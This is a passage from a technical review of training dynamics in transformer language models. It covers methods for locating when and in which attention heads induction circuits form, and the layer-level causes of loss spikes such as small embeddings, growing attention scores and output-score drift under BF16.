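Credits based on the average loss can also hide changes that cancel across examples. If a change in a head's weights lowers the loss by 0.3 on half of the examples and raises it by 0.3 on the rest, the head gets no credit. Such conflicts may be common late in training. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) attributes a slowdown in language models' loss reduction to gradients that increasingly oppose each other, so that lowering the loss on some examples raises it on others.

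Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore calculate credit for single examples, and along chosen directions in weight space instead of for single weights. They call the method POLCA:

1. At regular checkpoints, find the direction in which the average loss curves most, leaving out directions already chosen.
2. For each example and direction, multiply the gradient along the direction by the movement along it. Add a correction of half the curvature times the squared movement.
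3. Add up these credits over time, which gives each example a separate loss curve for every direction.
4. Discard directions along which the average loss rose, then group examples whose curves have similar shapes.

They tested the method on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits require carrying a 1 from the column to the right, and they checked whether any group consisted mainly of such digits. They also counted the groups with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning a curve that bent most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

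| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of each output token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Credit of single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Credit along random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| Credit along high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

With random digits, a carry into the tens or hundreds place happens just under half the time, so grouping by loss barely separated carries from other digits. Random directions separated them almost as well as high-curvature ones, which suggests that curvature was not essential for this. Curvature mattered much more for finding late changes. But every curve has a sharpest bend, even if it is slight, so the last column does not measure how abrupt the changes were.

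The comparison with single weights is also limited, because Kangaslahti and colleagues used only the 50 weights with the largest final values. It does not show that assigning credit to whole heads or layers would miss the carrying skill.

In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the loss moved in opposite ways for noun phrases that rename a preceding noun and noun phrases that don't, such as those in a list. Groups based on the ordinary loss showed sudden changes only very early in training.

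These directions can span many layers, so finding a hidden breakthrough does not show where in the network it occurs. Summing the squares of a direction's entries within each head would show where the direction is concentrated. The experiments instead focused on which examples improve together.

### Credit for heads while induction heads form

No published study appears to have calculated credit for individual heads while induction heads form. Vázquez and colleagues calculated it for each head's query, key and value weights, but only as a total over all of training. Heads in the same layer mostly had similar totals, but they differed widely in a few layers, including the third and seventh of the next-token model.

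In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) assigned credit to training examples instead of weights. They estimated which examples most influenced induction heads in the Pythia models. Removing or adding a small share of these examples changed how the heads emerged, while doing the same with random examples had no effect. Repetitive text such as LaTeX and XML was especially influential. The experiment tests the data's causal effect, but it does not show which weights moved first.

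The item-label model of Muşat and colleagues suggests what credits for an induction circuit might look like. Under plain gradient descent, each credit is proportional to the squared gradient, so their equations give the ratio between the two attention layers. For 16 pairs, with β as the strength of the second layer's attention weights, the results are:

| β | First layer: attention on the preceding item | First layer's credit ÷ second layer's |
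|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 52% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 77% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.4 |

The first layer gets more credit while the previous-token pattern is forming, and the second layer gets more once that pattern is strong. A single total for the transition would hide this change. Using AdamW, which has separate step sizes for each parameter, would also change the ratio of credit between the layers.

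Measuring these credits in a small language model should be feasible. One could compute the gradient on a fresh batch at the midpoint of each step, then multiply it by the movement of the weights. In the two-weight example, the midpoint gradient alone gives a total within 0.03% of the true change in loss. One extra backward pass per step would provide credits for every head. It would roughly double training time, about the same increase that Zhu and colleagues reported.

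## Do head-level statistics show where induction heads form?

Head-level statistics only partly show where induction heads form. The closest published test measured the Hessian trace of all 16 heads in a small language model while its induction circuit formed. The trace clearly distinguished one of the two induction heads, but the other's trace was much like that of an ordinary head. The refined local learning coefficient, a different measure of the loss landscape, distinguished both from the rest.

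A useful signal should change when the induction heads form, and in the right heads. Ideally, it would also change early enough to give a warning, and not change where no induction head is forming. Random guessing gives a baseline for choosing the right heads. There are 120 possible pairs among the 16 heads, so a random guess has a 1 in 120 chance of picking both induction heads. Knowing that induction heads form in the second layer narrows the choice to 28 pairs, and a single head picked at random from that layer is an induction head a quarter of the time.

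### The Hessian traces of 16 heads

Wang and colleagues studied the three-million-parameter model whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. Each of its two layers has eight heads. Heads are labeled by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 1:7 is the eighth head in the second layer. The induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7, and the previous-token heads are 0:1 and 0:4. Head 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token. The other eleven are "multigram" heads, which mainly help predict common sequences of three or four tokens.

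The researchers estimated traces with Hutchinson's method. For the whole model, the trace showed some of the stage boundaries:

| Boundary | Training step | What begins | Whole-model trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 to LM2 | 900 | Common sequences | Shows the boundary |
| LM2 to LM3 | 6,500 | Previous-token heads | Misses the boundary |
| LM3 to LM4 | 8,500 | Induction heads | Shows the boundary |
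| LM4 to LM5 | 17,000 | Convergence | Keeps rising, while the learning coefficient mostly levels off |

The trace could therefore show when the induction stage began, but it did not show the earlier stage in which the first half of the circuit developed.

The traces of single heads partly separated the head types in the first layer. For both previous-token heads, the trace levelled off in the middle of training and stayed level until their connection to the induction heads was strongest. Wang and colleagues measured that connection with a composition score, which is high when a later head's keys read from the directions in which an earlier head writes. The current-token head's trace differed in size from those of the other heads. The multigram heads' traces each peaked near the end of LM2 or LM3.

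The results for the second layer were less clear. Head 1:7 peaked later than the other heads, but 1:6 could plausibly belong with the multigram heads. Picking out 1:7 alone is weak evidence that the trace finds induction heads, because a random pick would be right one time in four and the researchers already knew each head's role. They could also recognise a peak only after the curve had started to fall, so it gives no advance warning.

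The curves were also noisy. Heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 had uneven plateaus with no obvious peak. Treating the end of a plateau as the relevant point fails for head 1:6, whose trace has two peaks. The second peak could be a separate event, the end of a plateau that began with the first, or noise.

Measuring each head as a single block may have hidden part of the signal. VO weights are usually sharper than QK weights, so they probably account for most of a head's trace. If a head's QK trace tripled from 2 to 6 while its VO trace stayed at 20, the total would rise by only 18%. For the same reason, these results cannot show whether QK curvature rises and falls as predicted.

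The traces on code were much noisier and showed no change at most stage boundaries. This was unexpected, because code often repeats variable names and other syntax, which should have made the induction heads easier to see. Some earlier runs with less computation had given smoother curves, so Wang and colleagues suspect a problem with the method and call these results inconclusive.

They also tried two related statistics on the whole model. The trace of the Fisher information had much the same shape as the Hessian trace but was noisier, partly because the model had to generate new text at each checkpoint. The Hessian's approximate rank, which counts eigenvalues above a threshold, missed boundaries that other methods found and depended heavily on the threshold. A fixed threshold of 500 gave a nearly flat curve early in training, when eigenvalues were small, while a threshold that moved with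 the largest eigenvalue gave a curve with no clear interpretation.

### The refined local learning coefficient

The refined local learning coefficient measures how freely one head's weights can vary before the loss rises, with all other weights fixed. It depends on the volume of settings of the head's weights that raise the loss by less than a small amount t. If halving t shrinks this volume by a factor of 2^λ, the coefficient is λ.

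Suppose the head has a single weight w and the loss rises from its minimum as w². The range of w that keeps the loss within t of the minimum is then proportional to √t, so the learning coefficient λ is ½. A loss of 100w² also gives ½, even though its curvature is 100 times higher. A loss of w⁴ gives ¼, although its curvature at zero is zero. The exact coefficient depends on the power at which the loss grows along each direction, not on the constant multiplying it, so rescaling the weights doesn't change it.

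Wang and colleagues could only estimate this quantity. They moved a head's weights around with noisy gradient steps, while a restoring force pulled the weights back towards their starting values. The estimate is 30 times the average rise in the loss during this walk. With their settings and a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h should contribute 15h / (30h + 200):

| Curvature along one direction | Contribution to the trace | Contribution to the estimated coefficient |
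|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 |

The largest eigenvalue of the whole model reached about 5,000 during training. If the curvature along one direction rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the trace would rise by 4,000, but the estimated coefficient would rise by less than 0.003. This could explain why the trace was less stable and kept rising after LM4. However, curvatures well below 7 contribute to the estimate nearly in proportion to their size, so the two measures should largely agree on flat heads.

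The two methods are unlikely to share measurement errors, because the trace uses second derivatives at one point and the coefficient uses first derivatives at many nearby points. Agreement between them therefore supports the measurements, but it doesn't provide two independent reasons to think that a head has formed a circuit.

The coefficient separated the head types much better. Wang and colleagues gave the curves for each layer to four clustering algorithms, which group similar curves without using any information about what the heads do. The curves covered all of training, on both general text and code. In the second layer, the algorithms consistently separated heads 1:6 and 1:7 from the other six. Two heads picked at random from that layer would be this pair one time in 28.

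Finding induction heads this way still depends on human judgment. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye because standard measures of cluster quality did not work well with only eight curves per layer. And although an algorithm can group two heads together, someone has to examine them to learn that they perform induction.

Three more training runs provide a stronger test. Of the four runs, two developed two induction heads and two developed one. Groups fitted to the first run mostly matched the head types in the new ones, with some errors in the first layer. In one run, for example, the method labelled a previous-token head as a current-token head. The stages were less consistent, since some runs had no LM3.

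The coefficient also showed when each head formed. At the end of training, 1:6 and 1:7 had nearly the same value on general text, but 1:6 had a much higher value on code. Its curve on code also rose and peaked several thousand steps later than 1:7's. To check this, the researchers removed one induction head at a time and measured in-context learning. It improved at different times depending on which head remained, matching the curves. The Hessian trace had therefore given no clear sign of 1:6, the induction head that formed last.

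The estimate may be unreliable during a transition because its theory assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. If the loss curves downward strongly enough, the restoring force cannot hold the weights near their starting point. Wang and colleagues say they have reason to trust the order of the heads' values but cannot guarantee the values themselves. The coefficient also needs more careful tuning than the trace.

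In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence for learning coefficients is mostly retrospective. Researchers have matched changes in the coefficient to events they already knew about, but nobody has used it to predict a transition before it occurred.

### Removing the same heads

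Ablation measures how much the loss rises when a head's output is replaced. Wang and colleagues tried replacing the output with zeros, its average over the data, and the head's output on a different text. The three versions mostly gave curves of similar shape, and the third separated the heads most clearly. The next table compares ablation with the two landscape measures on selected heads.

| Head | Role at the end of training | Hessian trace | Refined coefficient | Ablation |
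|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 and 0:4 | Previous-token | Noisy plateaus | Distinct from most multigram heads | Effect grows in LM4 |
| 0:5 | Current-token | Unusual size | Clearly distinct | Effect peaks in LM4, then falls |
| 0:0 | Multigram | Shares a peak with similar heads | Similar shape to other multigram heads, but larger | Unusually large effect until LM5 |
| 1:6 | Induction | Resembles multigram heads | Groups with 1:7 | Not clearly distinct |
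| 1:7 | Induction | Later peak | Groups with 1:6 | Effect grows clearly in LM4 |

Head 1:7 stood out more clearly than 1:6 in both ablation and the Hessian trace, possibly because 1:7 was already performing induction when 1:6 formed, so 1:6 made less difference to the loss on general text. If so, 1:6 would be hard to detect with any method that measures how much the loss depends on one head while the other remains in place.

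A search for induction heads based on ablation scores would have wrongly flagged head 0:0. Removing this head had a large effect for much of training, but early on it mainly attended to spaces between words. The ablation score correctly showed that the head was unusual, but not why.

Some apparent false alarms may reflect real changes other than the formation of induction heads. During LM4, multigram heads in the two layers also became more closely connected. Head 1:5, which closes brackets and quotation marks, began to rely on first-layer multigram heads to match nested brackets. A change in a statistic for 1:5 during LM4 could therefore reflect the formation of this multigram circuit instead of an induction circuit. Timing alone cannot distinguish them because both develop in the same stage.

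All three methods ranked the heads in a similar order at the end of training. The coefficient's advantage came mostly from the shapes of its curves, so measuring only the finished model would have hidden much of the difference between the methods.

### How far each head's weights moved

A much simpler signal is how far a head's weights move. An informal experiment posted on an online forum measured this in public transformers with one, two and three layers, using the squared change in each head's weights between saved checkpoints, divided by the number of weights. The idea was that a head might change quickly while it learned its role and then change less.

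In the two- and three-layer models, the future induction heads often, but not always, moved more than the other heads. One head in the one-layer control model also moved much more than the rest, although a one-layer model cannot form an induction circuit. Identifying induction heads by picking the fastest-moving head would therefore have produced a false positive in that model.

The timing was no more specific to induction heads. The trend in the amount of movement reversed around the induction window in the deeper models, but it also did so in the one-layer model. Later variation was much larger, probably because the learning rate changed near five billion tokens. The learning rate also rose over the first 300 million tokens, which could have shaped the early part of the curves.

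The checkpoints were unevenly spaced, which makes changes over time harder to interpret. Doubling the gap between checkpoints quadruples the squared change if weights move steadily in one direction, but only doubles it if they move back and forth at random. Comparing heads over the same interval avoids much of this problem, so the results are more useful for finding heads than for determining when the transition happened.

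The optimizer can also hide differences between heads. With AdamW, how far a head moves depends less on the size of its gradients than on whether they keep pointing in the same direction. A repeat of the experiment could record both the total length of each head's steps and its final distance from its starting point, to distinguish heads that move steadily in one direction from those that mostly move back and forth.

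### Whole-model curvature in other transitions

The clearest evidence of a saddle comes from a different task, predicting line breaks in artificial text with a fixed line width. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on this task, which requires keeping track of how many characters the current line contains. During training, the model developed an internal representation in which successive character counts lie in order along a curve, and it began predicting line breaks accurately at the same time.

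During this transition, the attention weights changed mainly along a few directions, and a direction of negative curvature appeared in the loss landscape and then disappeared. We would expect this from a network leaving a saddle. Starting with smaller weights also slowed the transition, as it does in Rawal and DeWeese's models.

To test whether the model used the representation, Chaudhari removed the part of the model's activations that held the character count. Removing it had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the representation formed. This shows that the model came to depend on the count, but not whether the negative curvature started the change.

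Negative curvature is a more reliable sign of a transition than a high trace, because rescaling the weights cannot create or remove it. But it is not enough to identify a head, since the direction of negative curvature may involve weights throughout the network. A test on induction heads would need to check whether that direction is concentrated in the heads that become induction heads, and whether it appears before their induction attention patterns do.

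Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, looked for transitions by combining curvature with a measure of the model's activations. They trained models with one, two and three layers on 25,000 artificial sentences whose grammar and meaning they controlled. Their curvature score is

trace of the Hessian / √(effective rank)

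The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that share the curvature. A trace of 100 gives a score of 50 if the effective rank is 4, and 20 if it is 25. The score is therefore high when the curvature is large and concentrated in a few directions.

The second measure, intrinsic dimension, estimates in how many independent ways a layer's activations vary. Aljaafari and colleagues averaged it over all layers. In every model, curvature rose early and then fell, while the dimension rose and levelled off. They interpret the point where the two curves cross as the transition. The curves crossed near step 5,000 in the largest model and after step 30,000 in the smallest.

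The exact point where the two curves cross has little meaning because they have different units. Measuring the loss in bits instead of nats would multiply the curvature score by about 1.44 and move the crossing without changing the network. The fall in curvature and the levelling-off of the dimension are more informative.

This method does not locate induction heads either. Both quantities describe the model as a whole, and the pattern appeared even in the one-layer model. In the two-layer model, curvature spiked repeatedly throughout training. Treating each spike as a sign of a new ability would have meant counting many new abilities, but Aljaafari and colleagues attribute the spikes to recurring reorganisation and unstable optimization.

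The crossing did not clearly come before changes in behaviour either. The models' ability to produce words of the right type improved and stabilised early, while their internal representations kept changing. In the largest model, small classifiers trained on each layer's activations became less certain about word categories in the middle layer near the crossing and more certain in the top layer. This points to particular layers, but the evidence comes from activations, not curvature.

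### Measuring activations instead

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured activations head by head in three much larger models, using up to ten saved checkpoints of each. Two of them, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters. The third, OLMoE, has seven billion but uses only about one billion for each token.

At every checkpoint, each model processed 2,000 sequences in which a random pair of tokens, A and B, appeared once and A appeared again later. Xu recorded every head's output at the second A and computed its participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions in which the output varies across sequences. For example, an output that varies equally along four directions has a ratio of 4.

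The study also measured how strongly each head attended to the token after the first A, compared with other positions. It called a head an induction head once this selectivity exceeded 50. The most selective induction head at the end of Pythia's training developed as follows:

| Training tokens | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
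| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The participation ratio rose sharply by 0.54 billion tokens, while selectivity was first measured above 50 at 6.3 billion. Xu describes this as a roughly 12-fold lead. But the table has no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens, so selectivity could have passed 50 soon after 1.07 billion. A separate measurement in the same study found a Pythia head with a selectivity of 125 at about 2.1 billion tokens. If this was the same head, the lead was at most about fourfold. The participation ratio also halved after its first rise, so someone watching it during training might have dismissed the rise as temporary.

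In all ten final induction heads that Xu sampled across the three models, the participation ratio was high at or before the checkpoint at which the head passed the selectivity threshold. For previous-token heads, however, the two signals appeared at the same checkpoint.

In these results, induction heads usually had a high participation ratio before they became induction heads, but a high ratio was a poor predictor of which heads would become one. When Xu ranked heads by their participation ratio over training, many other heads ranked above the induction heads. Some were general-purpose heads in the first two layers. Others were attention sinks, which direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. By the end of training, sinks made up between 58% and 81% of the heads in the three models.

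Xu had to add the selectivity test to pick out the induction heads, and that test requires knowing what an induction head does. The test sequences also contained the induction pattern from the start. Curvature requires less prior knowledge, but it also depends on whether the chosen text uses the ability.

Xu examined the singular values of the output matrices of 640 heads. Heads with varied outputs tended to have output matrices that used more directions, but these weight statistics did not predict which heads performed induction. Their largest correlation with induction selectivity was only 0.29 in absolute value.

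A correct answer is also harder to define for the larger models, because their induction heads changed during training. Xu compared the first induction heads to form with those present at the end of training. Of all the heads in either group, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had selectivities of 165 and 156, which later fell to 3 and 1.

A statistic could therefore correctly identify the heads that first formed an induction circuit and still seem wrong when checked against the finished model. The fair comparison is with the heads that perform induction at the time of the transition. Even then, an attention test can miss part of the circuit. One of the two OLMoE heads that lost their induction patterns later attended to earlier copies of the current token, which is another step in finding a repeated sequence. Removing it from the final model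 still lowered induction accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Removing heads that had turned into attention sinks no longer made a clear difference.

Each of these large models comes from a single training run, so another run might yield different heads. The finding that membership changes is more reliable, because it appeared in all three models and at several selectivity thresholds.

### Sharp totals from gradual parts

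All of these searches could fail even if every measurement were accurate, because a sudden change in the whole model need not involve a sudden change in any one head. Barez and colleagues give the example of several heads that gradually develop induction behaviour and together produce a sharp transition. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that the effects of such heads on the loss add up.

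Adding contributions together cannot make the total change more abruptly than its parts, though. Suppose ten heads all lower the loss, and none makes more than 20% of its contribution within any 1,000 steps. If their contributions add up, the total cannot make more than 20% of its change within any 1,000 steps either. For the total to change more abruptly, the components must affect each other, or the measure must respond non-linearly to their combined strength.

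An induction circuit involves this kind of interaction because it needs two layers. If the strengths of a previous-token head and an induction head both grow evenly from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, and the circuit's strength is their product, then each head makes 20% of its change in the last 2,000 steps, but the circuit makes 36%. If a third part also has to grow in the same way, the circuit makes 49% of its change in those steps.

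With additive heads, the problem is noise. Suppose each of ten heads lowers the loss by 0.01, and each measurement has a random error of about 0.01. No single head would stand out from the noise, but the transition would be clear in the whole model, where the total change is 0.1 and the error is only about 0.03 if the errors are independent.

Barez and colleagues also answer this objection. If a head changed gradually, a measurement that shows a gradual change is correct. Researchers can locate a transition by finding heads that changed more over the whole period than comparable heads did, even without an equally sudden change in any one component. Repeated measurements can reduce the noise.

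A single stage can also include the formation of more than one head. In the two-layer model, heads 1:7 and 1:6 formed several thousand steps apart within one stage of 8,500 steps. Looking only for changes that match the timing of the whole stage could miss the separate formation of each head.

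## Which part of a large language model does a loss spike come from?

Researchers have traced loss spikes in transformers to the embeddings, the attention scores and the output layer. In each case, some quantity becomes too large or too small, and controlling it prevents spikes in experiments. Layer-by-layer gradients are a less reliable guide to the source of a spike, because a fault in one layer often produces an abnormal gradient in another.

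Loss spikes are still common in large training runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the training of six open language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. It counts a spike whenever the loss rises more than five times its typical fluctuation above its recent median. The largest model had 376 spikes during pretraining, including those on branches that the team later discarded by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Many were brief, but one raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps.

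Unusual text can trigger a spike, but the state of the network matters too. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found that skipping the batches that triggered spikes only postponed the spikes. In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, Tian and Paquette (2026) trained two models on the same data in the same order but with different random starting weights, and the models spiked at different steps.

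### Small embeddings

Layer normalization divides each vector by its standard deviation, σ, so it amplifies the gradient that passes back through it when σ is small. At σ = 0.02, the gradient grows about 50-fold.

In *Spike No More* (2023), Takase, Kiyono and colleagues point out that a common way of initializing language models creates this situation. It gives the embeddings a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)), where d is the length of each token's vector. This is 0.02 for d = 1,000 and 0.01 for d = 4,000, so the multiplier is larger in wider models. In their experiments, a model with 1.7 billion parameters did spike more often than one with 350 million.

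In a Pre-LN model, the gradient can also bypass each block along the residual stream. For an MLP block, Takase and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much the gradient can grow on its way back:

1 + s₁s₂(√d + √m)² / σ

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two weight matrices, m is the width of the MLP's hidden layer, and the 1 comes from the residual path. The derivation ignores the MLP's nonlinearity. With 24 layers, d = 1,000, m = 4,000 and the usual starting weights, the numerator of the fraction is about 0.52. The limit is then 27 for σ = 0.02 but only 1.8 for σ = 0.63. The first layers are the most exposed because the stream there still consists mostly of the small embeddings.

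The researchers compared four versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Perplexity measures prediction error on a standard test text, so lower is better.

| Version | Spikes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 22.58 |
| Embedding gradients cut to a tenth | Yes | 22.00 |
| Embeddings normalized | No | 21.29 |
| Embeddings multiplied by √d | No | 21.29 |

Multiplying the embeddings by √d raises σ to 0.63. With the same change, a 13-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.0003, while the standard version's loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps and its gradients became too large for training to continue. At 0.0001, both versions trained normally and ended with similar perplexity. Small embeddings therefore make training more likely to fail, but failure also depends on the learning rate.

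*GLM-130B* (2022) describes an earlier remedy, scaling down the embedding gradients. Training usually collapsed a few steps after a spike in the gradient norm, and early in training the embedding gradients were often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. With this scaling, the final run had only three late divergences.

The comparison by Takase and colleagues suggests that this remedy leaves the cause of the spikes in place. Cutting the embedding gradients doesn't change σ, so the gradient signal still grows before it reaches other weights in the first layers. With Adam, the cut should have little effect on the embeddings' own steps, because Adam largely cancels the change of scale. The cut may help mainly by lowering the total gradient norm that triggers clipping. But GLM-130B used a Post-LN design, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

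A large embedding gradient is not necessarily a warning sign either. *Stable Language Model Pre-training by Reducing Embedding Variability* (2024) notes that in Pre-LN models, gradient norms are usually larger in earlier layers and largest at the embeddings. As with curvature, the useful comparison is with the same block's values earlier in training.

Weight norms suggested a problem in the same part of the network in *BloombergGPT* (2023), a language model for finance. After the overall gradient norm had risen steadily from about step 12,000, the developers plotted the weight norm of every component. Only the first layer's input normalization departed from the general trend. The developers restored a normalization step for the embeddings that they had removed, but they also changed other things, so the later runs don't confirm the diagnosis.

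### Growing attention scores

Attention scores grow when the query and key weights grow, and large scores make a head fragile. Suppose two tokens have scores of 500 and 495. The softmax gives the first token 99.3% of the attention. If an update lowers its score by 2%, to 490, its share drops to 0.7% and the head's output changes abruptly. Before that update, the softmax is saturated, so the query and key weights receive very little gradient from this position.

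One way to detect this is to measure attention entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the attention on each token. It is 6.9 when a head attends equally to 1,000 tokens and zero when it attends to only one. A rapid fall towards zero is called attention entropy collapse. In Zhai and colleagues' temperature experiment, forcing attention to sharpen early in training was enough to make an image transformer unstable.

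Entropy can fall a long way without saturating the softmax, though. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, shows that the largest possible response of the attention weights to a small change in the scores is proportional to

4S(1 − S)

where S is the total attention on a group of tokens, chosen to be as close to one half as possible. Attention of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 divides into two equal halves, so the sensitivity is 1, the maximum. If one token has 90% of the attention, the sensitivity is 0.36. Emadi trained three Pre-LN models with 774 million parameters for 2,000 updates. The average largest attention weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median sensitivity stayed above 0.99 in every sampled layer. Only a minority of positions became much less sensitive.

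Query-key normalization limits the scores directly. If it gives every query and key in a 128-dimensional head a length of √128, their dot product cannot exceed 128, and the score is at most 11.3 after the usual division by √128. Implementations often add a learned scale, which can raise this limit. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found moderate scores in every layer of a 160-million-parameter language model and no runaway growth. But in *DriveZero* (2026), which trained a vision model for driving, the largest query-key product reached 5,125 despite normalization.

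Clipping individual heads gives a more precise location. According to *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), the developers of Kimi K2, a large open language model, identified sudden growth of the scores in certain heads as the main cause of loss spikes. They introduced QK-Clip, which *Motif 3* (2026) also uses in a large training run:

1. During training, record each head's largest attention score. The attention routine already tracks this value, so the extra cost is negligible.
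2. After each update, compare the value with a threshold.
3. If it is too high, shrink that head's query and key weights until the largest score equals the threshold.

If the largest score is 250 and the threshold is 100, multiplying both matrices by √0.4, or about 0.63, brings the score down to 100. When several heads share one key matrix, Motif 3 applies less of the correction to the keys so that repeated clipping doesn't steadily shrink the shared weights. In DriveZero, clipping kept the largest product at 995 and removed the loss spikes that appeared without it.

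A head with a high score isn't necessarily faulty. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a threshold of 100 would have altered about 27 attention-sink heads whose scores are large by design. For its comparison run with clipping, the study instead set each head's threshold 10% above that head's largest score in the first ten steps.

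Clipping also doesn't remove every source of instability. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) compared it with query-key normalization in 14-layer language models. The two worked about equally well at a low learning rate, but training with clipping became unstable at high ones, possibly because clipping acts only after an update has made the attention scores too large.

### Drifting output scores

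In the output layer, the gradient for each token's row of weights is (p − y) times the vector entering the layer. Here p is the token's predicted probability, and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Over the vocabulary, p and y each sum to 1, so the gradients of all the rows sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average row unchanged.

Adam breaks this balance by rescaling each weight's step separately. Suppose the gradients for three tokens are −0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. If Adam turns them into steps of equal size, one row moves up and two move down, so the average moves down. Over many updates, all the output scores can drift together far from zero.

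A common remedy, first used for Google's PaLM model, is to add a penalty called z-loss:

λ (log Z)², where Z = Σ exp(score)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and log Z is the log-partition value. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged but shifts log Z by that amount. If log Z starts near zero and λ has its usual value of 0.0001, raising every score by 100 adds about 1 to the loss.

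In exact arithmetic, this drift should be harmless. Chen and colleagues attribute the resulting failures to rounding. Large models usually train with BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two or three significant digits. Between 512 and 1,024, it can represent only multiples of 4. Two tokens with scores of 0 and 1.5 differ in probability by a factor of 4.5. If both scores drift up by 700, BF16 rounds the new scores, 700 and 701.5, to 700, and the tokens get equal probability.

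To test this explanation, the researchers trained 28-million-parameter models on far more data than usual and changed only the precision of the output layer. All the models used query-key normalization to rule out growing attention scores as the cause.

| Output layer | Result |
|---|---|
| BF16 for both storage and calculation | Diverged first |
| 32-bit storage, BF16 calculation | Diverged later |
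| 32-bit throughout | Stable in all five runs |

The output scores grew in the stable version too, so growth alone did not cause the failure. The warning sign was the rounding error, which grew by orders of magnitude before each divergence. The researchers measured this error by recalculating the scores in 32-bit precision from the same activations. Three remedies kept it small and prevented the failure: z-loss, subtracting the average row after every update, and training the output layer with SGD with momentum instead of AdamW.

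This is strong evidence for the location, because changing the arithmetic of one layer determined whether the whole model failed. But the result concerns slow divergences that never recover. The models were also trained with unusually high learning rates and without weight decay, and weight decay is known to delay the problem. A separate type of brief spike mostly disappeared when the normalization layers had learned scales.

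Gradient and curvature statistics would be poor early detectors here. A shared shift leaves both unchanged in exact arithmetic, so they can look normal until rounding errors begin to affect training.

### Does the gradient norm give a warning?

*K2-Horizon* tested whether the gradient norm of the whole model predicted loss spikes in its 375-billion-parameter model, estimating the odds that a spike would begin at each step while accounting for recent spikes and restarts. When the logarithm of the gradient norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation higher, the odds were 1.9 times as high in the first phase of pretraining and 1.8 times as high in the second. Including the norm from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction.

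Even a factor of 1.9 is a weak warning when spikes are rare. The path that led to the final model had 83 spikes in 210,000 steps during the first phase, or about one every 2,500 steps, so nearly doubling the odds still leaves less than one chance in a thousand at any given step. The developers also don't treat the rise as an independent warning, since it may already be part of the spike. The short delay that the GLM-130B team observed could have the same explanation.

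A gradient spike can also come from the data. In Emadi's experiments, several spikes occurred at the same updates across different random seeds, and even across Pre-LN and Post-LN models. The runs used the same text in the same order, so the text is a likelier explanation than a fault in any one layer.

Measuring each layer separately might give an earlier warning. Suppose a model has 100 parameter blocks, each with a gradient norm of 0.1, so the total norm is 1. If one block's norm triples, the total rises by only 4%, which batch noise could easily hide. The K2-Horizon analysis used only the total, so it doesn't show whether individual layers changed sooner.

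### Gradients that vanish in early layers

In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded gradients for every layer during a training failure in a 48-layer Post-LN language model with about 180 million parameters. The model trained stably for 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0006, but collapsed near step 2,644 at 0.0008. Between steps 2,640 and 2,650, gradient norms in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, while those in later layers changed much less.

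Before the collapse, attention had already made the vectors at different positions more alike, because it averages over earlier tokens. During the collapse, the vectors became almost identical, and the vectors entering each normalization became much longer. Normalization divides the backward signal by the size of its input, σ, so the signal shrank. The same 1/σ factor amplifies gradients when embeddings are small. In a Post-LN model, these reductions multiply across blocks. If each of the 96 attention and MLP blocks reduced the signal by 10%, only 0.004% would reach the first layer.

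With so little gradient, the early layers couldn't make the vectors different again. The loss stayed near the level a model can reach by predicting every token from its overall frequency. The gradient profile therefore helps explain why the model couldn't recover, but not what started the collapse. Wang and colleagues say they cannot explain why it began at that step.

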